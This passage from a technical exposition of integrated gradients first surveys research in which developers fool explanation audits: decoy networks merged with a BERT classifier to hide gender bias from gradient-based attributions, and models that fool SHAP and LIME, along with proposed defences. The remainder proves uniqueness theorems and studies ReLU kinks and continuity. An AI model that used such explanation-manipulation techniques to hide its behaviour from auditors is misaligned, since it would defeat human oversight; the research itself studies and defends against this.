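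Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, got a very different result for IG. They imagined a developer who wants to mislead an outside auditor and uses a second, smaller network as a decoy. They trained the decoy to have large derivatives for irrelevant words, such as the first word of a text, while predicting every label with equal probability. They then added its outputs to those of a classifier based on the language model BERT. The merged model made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time on sentiment analysis and 98% on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

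On sentiment analysis, they counted how often the first word had the highest score:

| Method | Original model | Merged model | Merged, after shrinking the original's derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad (averages over noisy copies of the input) | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the original classifier to have small derivatives, so that the decoy's derivatives would matter more. This barely reduced accuracy. It made IG much easier to mislead on sentiment analysis, but on the sentence-pair task IG still ranked the first word highest only 5.6% of the time.

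They also tried to hide gender bias in a classifier that labels the subject of a biography as a surgeon or a physician. They had trained it on data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. With the plain derivative method, the merged model's average score for words like "he" and "her" fell from 15% above that of other words to 56% below it. With IG it rose from 43% above to 54% above, so an auditor who used IG would still have seen the bias.

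Wang and colleagues explain IG's resistance by saying that models with identical outputs on all inputs must have identical IG scores, and that their two models were close enough to identical. This can't be the full explanation, because models with nearly identical outputs can have very different scores, as the small sine shows. Completeness may be another reason. If a decoy's output hardly changes between the baseline and the input, its scores must add up to almost nothing. When the decoy concentrates its effect on one word, there are no other large scores to cancel that word's score, so it must be small too. By contrast, a picture of the number 42 covers many pixels, whose positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum and still be large in absolute value. Anders and colleagues compared explanations after taking absolute values.

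This probably isn't the only reason. Wang and colleagues also built a decoy that draws attention to all the common function words in a text, where cancellation is possible. Without the extra fine-tuning, IG ranked such a word first in 10.0% of sentiment examples both before and after the merger. Their training rewarded large derivatives only at the actual input, whereas IG averages derivatives over the whole line.

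Large scores of opposite sign give an auditor a reason to investigate. In the bank's manipulated model, the absolute scores add up to 801, although the logit changes by only 1. But networks that haven't been manipulated can also have large scores that cancel, so such scores don't prove manipulation.

Anders and colleagues propose a more systematic defence, which is to keep only the part of an explanation that points along the surface of the data. Two models that agree on all the data must have the same derivatives in those directions. This projection gives both of the bank's logits weights of 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes, so the discrimination is visible again. With real images the surface is unknown and must be estimated. Estimating it for CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

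Later work has confirmed that derivatives are easy to manipulate during training. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) trained image classifiers so that their derivatives would highlight a meaningless patch in the top left corner, with no loss of accuracy. The explanations from SmoothGrad and from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's inner layers, also became uninterpretable, although the training had not targeted them. Recent attacks often change the input rather than the model. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) used inaudible changes to recordings to distort the explanations of deepfake detectors without changing the predicted label.

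The Shapley value's stronger guarantee doesn't protect it from a dishonest developer either. The guarantee requires two models to agree on partly switched inputs, which may never occur in real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains how an attack by Slack and colleagues exploits such inputs. Their model discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the artificial inputs used by two popular tools, SHAP (based on the Shapley value) and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input). *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated this attack to test AXE, a measure of the quality of explanations. The manipulated models used only a protected feature, while SHAP or LIME attributed their decisions to irrelevant features. AXE rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones in every comparison, but the test did not include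 IG.

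## Which sets of properties determine the method

Linearity, the exponent rule and C1 continuity together leave only one possible method. Fix a baseline $x'$ and an input $x$, and let $A$ be any rule that assigns $n$ scores to every function with continuous first derivatives on a box containing both points. Suppose that $A$ has these properties:

1. $A$ is linear.
2. For a monomial $M$ with exponents $m_1,\dots,m_n$, input $i$ receives $\frac{m_i}{|m|}M(x)$, and a constant gives every input zero.
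3. If a sequence of functions $G_k$ has C1 convergence to $F$, then $A(G_k)$ converges to $A(F)$.

Then $A$ is integrated gradients. IG has all three properties, so it remains to prove that no other method does.

### The proof

Start with polynomials. Any polynomial $p$ can be rewritten in powers of the distances from the baseline, as a finite sum of numbers $c_m$ times monomials. Linearity and the exponent rule then give

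$$A_i(p)=\sum_m c_m\,\frac{m_i}{|m|}\,(x-x')^m=\mathrm{IG}_i(p),$$

where the constant term contributes nothing. So $A$ and IG agree on every polynomial.

The next step is to approximate an arbitrary function $F$, together with its first derivatives, by polynomials. Sergei Bernstein's polynomials do this, and we can see why with coin tosses. We rescale the box so that every input runs from 0 to 1. For each input $i$, we take a coin that lands heads with probability $y_i$, toss it $k$ times, and let $S_i$ be the number of heads. The Bernstein polynomial $B_kF(y)$ is the average value of $F(S_1/k,\dots,S_n/k)$. It is a polynomial because the probability of each outcome is a polynomial in $y$. As $k$ grows, the fractions of heads concentrate around $y_1,\dots,y_n$ at a rate that doesn't depend on $y$, so $B_kF$ converges uniformly to $F$.

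Its derivatives converge too. Differentiating with respect to $y_1$ gives the average of

$$k\left[F\!\left(\tfrac{R+1}{k},\tfrac{S_2}{k},\dots\right)-F\!\left(\tfrac{R}{k},\tfrac{S_2}{k},\dots\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the number of heads in $k-1$ tosses of the first coin. The expression in the average is the slope of $F$ over a step of length $1/k$. By the mean value theorem, it equals $\partial F/\partial y_1$ at some point of that step, and the steps concentrate around $y$ as before. The same argument works for every other input, so $B_kF$ has C1 convergence to $F$.

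Each $B_kF$ is a polynomial, so $A(B_kF)=\mathrm{IG}(B_kF)$ for every $k$. By continuity, the left side converges to $A(F)$ and the right side to $\mathrm{IG}(F)$, so $A(F)=\mathrm{IG}(F)$.

For $y_2\,\sigma(4y_1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the scores of the Taylor polynomials diverge, but those of the Bernstein polynomials approach the IG scores:

| Scores for $y_2\,\sigma(4y_1)$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
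|---|---|---|
| $k=2$ | 0.194 | 0.788 |
| $k=10$ | 0.160 | 0.822 |
| $k=100$ | 0.152 | 0.830 |
| IG of the function itself | 0.151 | 0.831 |

The theorem doesn't list completeness or dummy among its assumptions. Both follow from it, since the only method left has them.

### The published versions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the result for real-analytic functions in Corollary 3 of *Distributing Synergy Functions*, with their Taylor condition in place of C1 continuity. Despite the gap in that condition, the corollary is correct that at most one method can satisfy it along with linearity and the exponent rule. Its claim that IG is such a method is false, because the scores of the Taylor polynomials can diverge. If the condition applies only to functions whose Taylor series converges on slightly more than the box, the whole corollary is correct, and its proof is the one above with Taylor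 polynomials instead of Bernstein's.

The 2025 paper repeats the corollary as Theorem 12 but leaves linearity out of the statement. The omission is presumably accidental, because the paper's summary table lists linearity among the theorem's assumptions. Without linearity, the theorem is false even after the repair to continuity.

### Each property is needed

To see why linearity can't be dropped, take the IG scores, add

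$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_1}(x')\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_2}(x')$$

to the score of input 1, and subtract it from the score of input 2. A monomial has a nonzero first derivative at the baseline only if it is a single input's distance to the first power, and then its derivative with respect to every other input is zero. The correction therefore vanishes for every monomial, and the exponent rule holds. Continuity holds as well, because C1 convergence includes convergence of the derivatives at the baseline. Yet with a zero baseline, the method gives $y_1+y_2$ the scores (2, 0) at $(1,1)$, where IG gives (1, 1). Doubling the function changes these scores to (6, −2) instead of (4, 0), because the correction quadruples.

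This method is also complete and satisfies dummy, so neither of those properties could have made up for the missing linearity.

The Shapley value shows that the exponent rule is needed. It is linear, and its scores are continuous in a stronger sense than C1 continuity requires, but it divides $y_1^2y_2$ equally between the two inputs.

An example without continuity takes more work, because the method has to behave perfectly on polynomials. With a zero baseline, consider the functions that are a polynomial plus a multiple of $e^{y_1y_2}$:

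$$F=p+c\,e^{y_1y_2}.$$

The exponential is not a polynomial, so $F$ determines the number $c$. Adding $c$ to the first IG score and subtracting it from the second gives a method that is linear and agrees with IG on polynomials, where $c=0$. At $(1,1)$, the scores of the Taylor polynomials of $e^{y_1y_2}$ converge to (0.859, 0.859), but the method gives the function itself the scores (1.859, −0.141), so the scores jump only in the limit.

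The axiom of choice allows an extension of $c$ to all functions with continuous derivatives. The extension can stay linear and be zero on every function of a single input, which preserves dummy. The resulting method is impractical, but it shows that two methods can agree on every polynomial and still differ on the sigmoid, unless some further property ties a method's values on polynomials to its values on the sigmoid.

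### A theorem about costs

The division rule is a strong assumption because it requires IG's attributions for every monomial. Someone who doubts IG can therefore doubt the rule for the same reasons. The older arguments for IG are meant to start from weaker assumptions.

Sundararajan and colleagues first stated that path methods are the only methods that satisfy linearity, completeness, dummy and *implementation invariance*, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. They then argued that IG is the only path method that treats symmetric inputs alike. For the first claim, they cited Friedman's theorem on cost sharing rather than giving their own proof, and remarked that cost sharing is mathematically the attribution problem with a baseline of zero.

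Friedman's theorem concerns *monotone* paths, along which each input moves from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing. It assumes that costs never fall, shares are never negative, the cost is zero when demand is zero, and the cost function has continuous derivatives. Under these conditions, a method satisfies additivity, completeness and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average over monotone paths. The weights may depend on the demands but not on the cost function. IG puts all the weight on one path, and the Shapley value divides it equally among $n!$ paths.

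Lundstrom and colleagues point out that networks don't meet these conditions. A network's output can fall as an input grows, so an attribution method has to allow negative scores, and then Friedman's theorem no longer applies. They also show that the conclusion itself is false for networks. Let $F=y_1y_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$, and take the path

$$(0,0)\to(0,1)\to(1,1)\to(1,0).$$

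The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 as $y_1$ increases, and returns to 0 as $y_2$ decreases, so the scores are (1, −1). Every monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ runs along the bottom edge of the square, where the output is 0, so its scores are (0, 0). No average of monotone paths can therefore produce (1, −1), even though the detour satisfies all four properties in the 2017 claim.

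The scores also make no sense, because $y_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input. The problem is worse for $y_1-y_1y_2$, where the same detour gives $y_1$ a score of zero and assigns the whole change of 1 to $y_2$, which didn't change. As Lundstrom and colleagues note, monotone path methods give an input a nonzero score if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the output changes, but not all attribution methods do. Sundararajan and colleagues had said that completeness is enough to guarantee this, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* repeats the claim.

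Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture a weaker version of the 2017 claim, in which the four properties force a method to be an average over paths that may turn back but whose length has an upper limit. The limit is necessary because each clockwise circuit of the unit square shifts one unit of credit for $y_1y_2$ from $y_2$ to $y_1$, and an average over unlimited numbers of circuits may not exist. They leave the conjecture open, but the method built from $e^{y_1y_2}$ refutes it, at least for anyone who accepts the axiom of choice. That method has all four properties but isn't continuous. An average over paths no longer than $L$ would be continuous, because a change of at most $\varepsilon$ in the derivatives would change each score by at most $L\varepsilon$.

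### Non-decreasing positivity

As a repair, Lundstrom and colleagues propose adding the condition that was built into Friedman's setting. This condition, *non-decreasing positivity*, requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline to their actual values. The detour violates it because $y_1y_2$ stays at zero between the baseline and the input, so it never falls, yet $y_2$ receives a score of −1.

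With this addition, linearity, completeness and dummy do single out the averages over monotone paths. The proof turns a network into a cost function by adding a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. Such a linear function exists because a function with continuous derivatives has a steepest slope on a closed box. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. Dummy and completeness determine the scores of the linear function, and linearity allows the proof to subtract them.

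Non-decreasing positivity also does the work of continuity, and the same device shows why. Suppose a method satisfies it along with linearity, completeness and dummy. Take two functions $F$ and $G$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between $\partial F/\partial y_i$ and $\partial G/\partial y_i$ in the box between the baseline and the input. For simplicity, assume that no input is below its baseline value. (If one is, reverse its sign.) Write $H=F-G$, choose a number $C$ larger than the size of any first derivative of $H$ in the box, and let

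$$K(y)=H(y)+\varepsilon\,y_i+C\sum_{j\ne i}y_j.$$

The derivative of $K$ with respect to $y_i$ is at least $-\varepsilon+\varepsilon=0$, and its other derivatives are at least $-C+C=0$. So $K$ never falls, and input $i$'s score for it can't be negative. By dummy, input $i$ receives nothing from the terms $Cy_j$, and by completeness it receives all of $\varepsilon(x_i-x'_i)$ from $\varepsilon y_i$. Linearity then gives

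$$0\le A_i(K)=A_i(H)+\varepsilon\,(x_i-x'_i).$$

Hence $A_i(H)$ is at least $-\varepsilon(x_i-x'_i)$. Repeating the argument with $-H$ shows that it is at most $\varepsilon(x_i-x'_i)$, so

$$|A_i(F)-A_i(G)|\le\varepsilon\,|x_i-x'_i|.$$

IG satisfies exactly this bound, and the bound implies C1 continuity. Uniqueness proofs that assume non-decreasing positivity therefore need no separate continuity axiom. The bound also implies that an input equal to its baseline value scores zero, which rules out the absurd scores that the detour produces.

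The argument uses completeness and dummy only to score the functions $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and the exponent rule gives those scores too. So the theorem at the start of this section remains true if non-decreasing positivity replaces continuity. This version is probably better for someone deciding whether to accept the assumptions, because a user can judge non-decreasing positivity directly, while continuity is a statement about infinite sequences of functions. The method built from $e^{y_1y_2}$ violates non-decreasing positivity because it gives $y_2$ a score of −0.141, even though the function never falls between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

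Non-decreasing positivity is less natural for the hidden units of a network. *Conductance*, a method that extends IG to hidden units, follows the units' values as the inputs move along the straight line, and those values may rise and then fall. Suppose that an input $u$ goes from 0 to 1, two hidden units compute $h_1=4u(1-u)$ and $h_2=u$, and the output is $h_1h_2$. The first unit and the output both start and end at 0. Conductance gives the units −2/3 and 2/3. As a function of the hidden units alone, this breaks non-decreasing positivity in the same way as the detour, but the scores still reflect how the units changed, since the first unit rose while $h_2$ was small and fell while $h_2$ was large. Lundstrom and colleagues take conductance as a sign that paths that turn back can be useful.

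### From monotone paths to the straight line

Averages over monotone paths are still a large family. The second step of the 2017 argument uses *symmetry preservation* to select IG from it. This property requires two inputs to receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal actual values and equal baseline values.

Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that this isn't enough, even among methods that use a single path. Symmetry preservation says nothing about two inputs whose values differ, so a method can follow the straight line when the values are equal and any other path when they aren't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example for inputs between 0 and 1, in which input $i$ follows

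$$\gamma_i(t)=x'_i+(x_i-x'_i)\,t^{(x_i-x'_i)^2}.$$

Under this method, inputs that change by the same amount move together, as they do under IG. But for $y_1y_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0.5)$, the first input moves as $t$ and the second as $0.5\,t^{1/4}$. This gives scores of (0.4, 0.1), whereas IG gives (0.25, 0.25).

A stronger symmetry axiom could require that swapping the values of two interchangeable inputs, in both the baseline and the actual input, swaps their scores. This still doesn't single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another method that meets the requirement, which follows the straight line except in two mirror-image cases. From $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ it moves the first input and then the second, and from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$ the second and then the first.

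These counterexamples work because the shape of the path changes from one pair of points to another. *Affine scale invariance* prevents this by requiring the scores to stay the same when someone changes the unit or zero point of an input and adjusts the model to match. If every input differs from its baseline value, such changes can turn the baseline into $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input into $(1,\dots,1)$. The path between any two such points is therefore a stretched copy of one standard path. All inputs have equal values at both ends of that standard path, so symmetry preservation applies to every pair of inputs.

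To see how symmetry forces the path to be straight, suppose the standard path is $y_1=t$, $y_2=t^2$. The first input is ahead throughout, and for the symmetric function $y_1y_2$ the scores are 1/3 and 2/3. The second input gets more because it does most of its moving when the first is already large. A path on which the first input is ahead at first and behind later could make the scores for $y_1y_2$ equal, so the proof uses a version of the product that is constant except on a stretch of the path where one particular input is ahead. The scores for that function are unequal, which contradicts symmetry. The inputs must therefore move together, so the path is straight.

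This proves that IG is the only method that uses a single monotone path, preserves symmetry and is affine scale invariant. The single-path requirement is necessary because the Shapley value satisfies every other condition, and so does an equal mixture of IG and the Shapley value, which gives $y_1$ seven twelfths of $y_1^2y_2$ at a zero baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue for a single path because it takes the least computation. That is a good reason to use IG, but it doesn't support the claim that IG divides credit correctly.

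Affine scale invariance also can't replace non-decreasing positivity. The 2020 paper that introduced Blur IG claimed, also relying on Friedman, that linearity, completeness, dummy and affine scale invariance single out the path methods. If the claim is about monotone paths, Lundstrom and colleagues refute it with a standard path that goes once around the unit square and then follows the diagonal. For $y_1y_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, this path gives $y_1$ a score of −2/3 and $y_2$ a score of 5/3, even though the function never decreases as either input rises from 0 to 1.

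### Proportional shares

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove, without referring to paths, that IG is the only method that satisfies *proportionality*, linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, as with a return on pooled investments.

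Their proof cites a cost-sharing theorem by Friedman and Moulin for the central step, but for polynomials a direct calculation is enough. Consider $(c_1y_1+c_2y_2)^3$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive numbers. A change of units turns this into the cube of a plain sum at $(c_1,c_2)$. The total to divide is $(c_1+c_2)^3$, and by proportionality the first input's fraction of it is $c_1/(c_1+c_2)$. So the first input receives

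$$c_1(c_1+c_2)^2=c_1^3+2c_1^2c_2+c_1c_2^2.$$

Linearity gives the same score in another form. Expanding the cube into monomials, the first input receives

$$c_1^3A_1(y_1^3)+3c_1^2c_2A_1(y_1^2y_2)+3c_1c_2^2A_1(y_1y_2^2)+c_2^3A_1(y_2^3).$$

The two expressions agree for every choice of $c_1$ and $c_2$, so their coefficients match. Matching the terms in $c_1^2c_2$ gives $3A_1(y_1^2y_2)=2$, so the first input gets two thirds of $y_1^2y_2$, as it does under IG. Similarly, it gets one third of $y_1y_2^2$. Repeating the argument with higher powers and more inputs gives the exponent rule for every monomial. Affine scale invariance extends the rule to other inputs and baselines, and the bound from non-decreasing positivity extends it to functions that aren't polynomials.

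Sundararajan and Najmi claimed in 2020 that linearity and affine scale invariance reduce any attribution problem to the difference between two cost-sharing problems, so that the economists' theorems would apply. Lundstrom and colleagues give the single-input score $F(x')-F(x)$ as a counterexample. It is linear and doesn't depend on units, but it is negative when $F(x)>F(x')$, and cost shares can't be negative. Adding non-decreasing positivity repairs the argument by excluding this score.

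Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for investors than for machine learning. But logistic regression applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of its inputs, so with a zero baseline, proportionality and affine scale invariance together divide the change in probability in proportion to each weight times its input. Many users of logistic regression would want this division, because reading the weights as relative contributions already means accepting something close to proportionality. For $\sigma(3y_1+y_2)$ at $(1,1)$, IG gives 0.362 and 0.121, a ratio of 3 to 1, just as for the logit. The Shapley value gives 0.352 and 0.130, a ratio of 2.7 to 1.

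A third way to determine the method uses *symmetric monotonicity*, which requires that larger derivatives give larger scores per unit of change in the input, even when comparing different inputs. Together with completeness and dummy, it implies the exponent rule, which fixes how a monomial is divided among its inputs. For functions with continuous derivatives, symmetric monotonicity also implies non-decreasing positivity, which controls the scores of functions other than monomials. This follows from comparing a non-decreasing function with the constant zero.

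### What the theorems take for granted

The routes differ in which property fixes the monomials, in which one extends the result to other functions, and in how many rival methods they exclude:

| What fixes the shares of a monomial | What extends them to other functions | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent rule, as an assumption | C1 continuity or non-decreasing positivity | All linear methods |
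| Proportionality, affine scale invariance and completeness | Non-decreasing positivity | All linear methods |
| Symmetric monotonicity, completeness and dummy | Symmetric monotonicity | All linear methods |
| Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance | The formula for path methods | Methods with a single monotone path |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that having several characterisations strengthens the case for IG, but that each of them "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". The second claim is mostly wrong about the 2025 theorems. None of them assumes the straight-line path. Only the theorem in the last row restricts the class to path methods, and it derives the straight line as a conclusion. The others cover every *baseline attribution method*, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define as any function that takes an input, a baseline and a model and returns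 one number for each input feature. This includes even the plain derivative, which ignores the baseline.

Still, the taxonomy's worry has something to it. Suppose that the inputs follow a curved path, with input $j$ covering the fraction $t^{a_j}$ of its change at time $t$, for some positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$. The calculation that gave IG's exponent rule now gives input $i$ the share

$$\frac{a_i\,m_i}{a_1m_1+\dots+a_nm_n}$$

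of a monomial. With $a_1=1$ and $a_2=2$, for example, $y_1^2y_2$ splits equally. Replace the exponent rule by this weighted rule, leave linearity and continuity as they are, and the proof at the start of this section shows that the curved path is the only method with those three properties. Every such path has its own uniqueness theorem. Uniqueness alone is therefore no reason to prefer IG, and the case for the straight line rests on whatever justifies equal weights.

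Symmetry between inputs is one possible justification, which is convincing when the inputs are pixels but weaker when one is an age and another an income. Affine scale invariance doesn't single out the straight path, because the curved paths satisfy it too. Proportionality and symmetric monotonicity both imply equal weights, but only if the model's scale for each input is taken as the right one, and a nonlinear change of scale can alter the shares.

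These theorems don't determine which baseline to use. They show that only one method satisfies the axioms for a given baseline. Two users who accept every axiom will therefore get different scores for the same photograph if one uses a black image as the baseline and the other uses a white one.

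## Networks with kinks, and small changes in the input

Many networks fall outside the uniqueness theorem based on C1 continuity, because their first derivatives are not continuous. They use ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so its graph has a kink there and the function has no derivative. The maximum of two numbers has the same kind of kink, since

$$\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b.$$

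Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this identity to treat networks with max layers as ReLU networks.

Functions with kinks are not real-analytic, and their Taylor polynomials can give the wrong scores. For example, $F=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1+y_2-1)$ is zero everywhere near a baseline of zero, so all its Taylor polynomials there are zero and give scores of (0, 0), although $F$ equals 2 at $(1,2)$. No other sequence of polynomials can converge to $F$ in the C1 sense either, because a uniform limit of continuous derivatives is continuous, and the derivatives of $F$ jump at the kink.

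The IG formula still works for this function. On the line to $(1,2)$, the argument of ReLU is $3t-1$, so both partial derivatives are 0 until $t=\tfrac13$ and 1 afterwards. Their average is 2/3, so the scores are 2/3 and 4/3, which add up to the correct total of 2. The derivatives don't exist at $t=\tfrac13$, but a single point doesn't affect an integral.

### Softplus as a smooth stand-in

*Softplus* is a smooth approximation to ReLU, with a parameter $\alpha$ that controls its sharpness:

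$$s_\alpha(z)=\frac{\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha}.$$

Softplus is always slightly larger than ReLU. The gap is widest at $z=0$, where it equals $\ln2/\alpha$, so it shrinks everywhere as $\alpha$ grows. Its slope is the sigmoid $\sigma(\alpha z)$, which approaches 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$. At zero the slope is one half for every $\alpha$. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes that a user can replace ReLU with softplus in a trained network without retraining it.

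Let $F_\alpha$ be the network $F$ with every ReLU replaced in this way. In 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\mathrm{IG}(F_\alpha)=\mathrm{IG}(F)$$

if almost all of the straight line avoids the kinks. Here "almost all" means that the values of $t$ at which the line is on a kink have total length zero. The result covers networks with finitely many units, built from ReLUs and real-analytic layers.

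Their proof first works through the network layer by layer. Near any point away from the kinks, each ReLU's argument is positive, negative or zero throughout a small region. If it is positive, the slope of softplus tends to 1, and if it is negative, the slope tends to 0, which matches ReLU in both cases. If the argument is zero throughout the region, its derivatives tend to zero in the softplus network, so the slope that multiplies them doesn't matter. By the chain rule, the derivatives of $F_\alpha$ therefore converge to those of $F$ at almost every point of the line.

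The slope of softplus is never more than 1, and the other layers have bounded derivatives on the box, so the derivatives of $F_\alpha$ have a bound that doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The dominated convergence theorem then guarantees that the integrals converge too. Pointwise convergence alone would not guarantee this, because a tall, narrow spike in a derivative could still contribute to the integral.

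For $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1+y_2-1)$, the score of input 1 in the softplus version is

$$\int_0^1\sigma\big(\alpha(3t-1)\big)\,dt=\frac{s_\alpha(2)-s_\alpha(-1)}{3},$$

and input 2 receives twice as much:

| Sharpness $\alpha$ | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.605 | 1.209 | 1.814 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 1.297 | 1.946 |
| 5 | 0.666 | 1.332 | 1.999 |
| Limit (ReLU) | 0.667 | 1.333 | 2 |

The totals below 2 are correct because each softplus version is a slightly different function, and its scores add up to that function's change in output.

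This result shows that IG behaves well under one kind of smoothing, but it doesn't rule out other methods for ReLU networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule them out by using non-decreasing positivity to extend several of their uniqueness theorems to these networks. Suppose a linear method satisfies non-decreasing positivity, completeness and dummy, and agrees with IG on smooth functions. Choose a smooth function $P$ whose derivative with respect to $y_1$ is never above that of $F$. Then $F-P$ never falls as $y_1$ grows. By the argument used to derive C1 continuity from non-decreasing positivity, $y_1$ must score at least as much for $F$ as for $P$. A suitable choice of $P$ brings this lower limit as close to 2/3 as desired. Smooth functions with larger derivatives give an upper limit that also approaches 2/3, so the method must give $y_1$ a score of 2/3, the same as IG.

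### When the whole line lies on a kink

Now let $F=\max(y_1,y_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Every point on the line has $y_1=y_2$, so the whole line lies on the kink. The partial derivatives don't exist there, so the IG formula is undefined.

The softplus version is $\ln(e^{\alpha y_1}+e^{\alpha y_2})/\alpha$. Both of its derivatives are one half on the whole line, so it gives scores of (0.5, 0.5) at every sharpness. Another smooth approximation is

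$$\frac1\alpha\ln\big(3e^{\alpha y_1}+e^{\alpha y_2}\big),$$

which also converges uniformly to the maximum. Its derivatives on the line are 3/4 and 1/4, and so are its scores. Replacing the 3 with other positive numbers produces every division in which both inputs receive something.

Non-decreasing positivity doesn't determine the attributions either. The derivative of the maximum with respect to $y_1$ is 0 on one side of the line and 1 on the other, so the argument with smooth functions above and below it shows only that $y_1$ receives between 0 and 1. Symmetry preservation does give (0.5, 0.5), because swapping the inputs never changes the maximum.

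Software still returns an answer here because it assigns ReLU a slope at zero, normally 0. Writing the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-y_2)+y_2$ then gives the scores (0, 1), since the ReLU contributes nothing, while writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2-y_1)+y_1$ gives (1, 0). The two programs compute the same function, so implementation invariance requires them to receive the same scores.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that IG meets this requirement because the scores depend only on the derivatives of $F$, which don't depend on how anyone programs $F$. That reasoning is correct wherever the formula is defined. On a kink, $F$ has no derivative, and the value the software returns depends on the program.

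The problem can occur even when the function has no kink. The linear function $y_1-y_2$ has IG scores of (1, −1) at $(1,1)$. But it also equals

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-y_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2-y_1),$$

and for this version the software returns (0, 0). The usual check of the total doesn't reveal the error, since both pairs add up to zero. In fact the check can never detect a bad choice of slope at a kink that the line follows. The ReLU's argument stays at zero along such a line, so its rate of change along the line is also zero, and the chosen slope multiplies that zero in the total.

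Switching to softplus gives the correct (1, −1) for this function, but it doesn't restore invariance in general. For example, $\max(\max(y_1,y_2),y_2)$ equals $\max(y_1,y_2)$, but its softplus version, $\ln(e^{\alpha y_1}+2e^{\alpha y_2})/\alpha$, gives (1/3, 2/3) instead of (1/2, 1/2).

Such cases have probability zero for a randomly chosen input. The kinks of the network's ReLUs fill no volume in the box (apart from ReLUs whose argument is zero throughout a region, which cause no problem), so on almost every straight line from the baseline, the points at kinks have total length zero. Real inputs are not random, however, and can produce them. In a product photograph with a perfectly white background, for example, a convolutional layer computes the same value at neighbouring background positions. A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small window, then receives tied values.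 With a black baseline, the background stays uniform along the whole line, so the ties last for the whole line too.

### Continuity in the input

C1 continuity is about changing the model while the input stays fixed, but users also care about slight changes in the input when the model stays the same. IG is continuous in one of these senses but not the other.

For the maximum of $y_1$ and $y_2$, with a baseline of zero, the scores at $(1,1.01)$ are (0, 1.01), because $y_2$ is larger everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, except at the baseline itself. At $(1.01,1)$ they are (1.01, 0). Each input changes by only 0.01 and the output is 1.01 in both cases, but all the credit moves from one input to the other. Lundstrom and colleagues make the same point with $|y_1-y_2|$. When $y_1=1$ and $y_2$ falls from just above 1 to just below it, the score of $y_1$ jumps from −1 to 1, although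 the output stays close to zero.

The Shapley value is continuous in the input whenever the model is, because it consists of differences between outputs. For the maximum, it changes only from (0.5, 0.51) at the first input to (0.51, 0.5) at the second. Someone who wants to know which input determines the maximum may still prefer IG's answer, since that does change when the other input becomes the larger one.

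IG is continuous at every input for which the line from the baseline avoids the network's kinks almost everywhere. Moving the input slightly then moves each point of the line slightly, and the derivatives change little except near the few points where the line crosses a kink. In a network with a single layer of ReLUs, each kink is a flat boundary, and the line can run along it only if the baseline lies on it. IG can therefore jump only if some ReLU's argument is exactly zero at the baseline. With a baseline of zero, this is true of every ReLU whose argument has no constant term.

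Adding a small constant inside the ReLU removes the jump in the example, but the scores remain sensitive to small changes in the input. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-y_2+0.001)+y_2$, the scores are (0.1, 0.909) at $(1,1.01)$ and (1.01, 0) at $(1.01,1)$. They now change continuously between the two inputs, but each still changes by about 0.91.

### A bound for smooth models

For smooth models, a theorem from 2022 limits how fast the scores can change. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant $K$ if moving its argument by a distance $d$ never changes its value by more than $Kd$. Lundstrom and colleagues assume that the gradient of $F$, the list of its partial derivatives, is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and that $|\partial F/\partial y_i|$ is never more than $M$. They prove that the score of input $i$, as a function of $x$, is then Lipschitz with a constant of at most

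$$M+\frac{|a_i-b_i|}{2}\,L,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the smallest and largest values that input $i$ can take.

To see where the terms come from, compare two inputs $x$ and $z$ with the same baseline. Write $\gamma_x(t)$ and $\gamma_z(t)$ for the points on their lines. The difference between the scores is

$$\begin{aligned}&(x_i-z_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}(\gamma_x(t))\,dt\\&\quad+(z_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\Big[\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}(\gamma_x(t))-\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}(\gamma_z(t))\Big]dt.\end{aligned}$$

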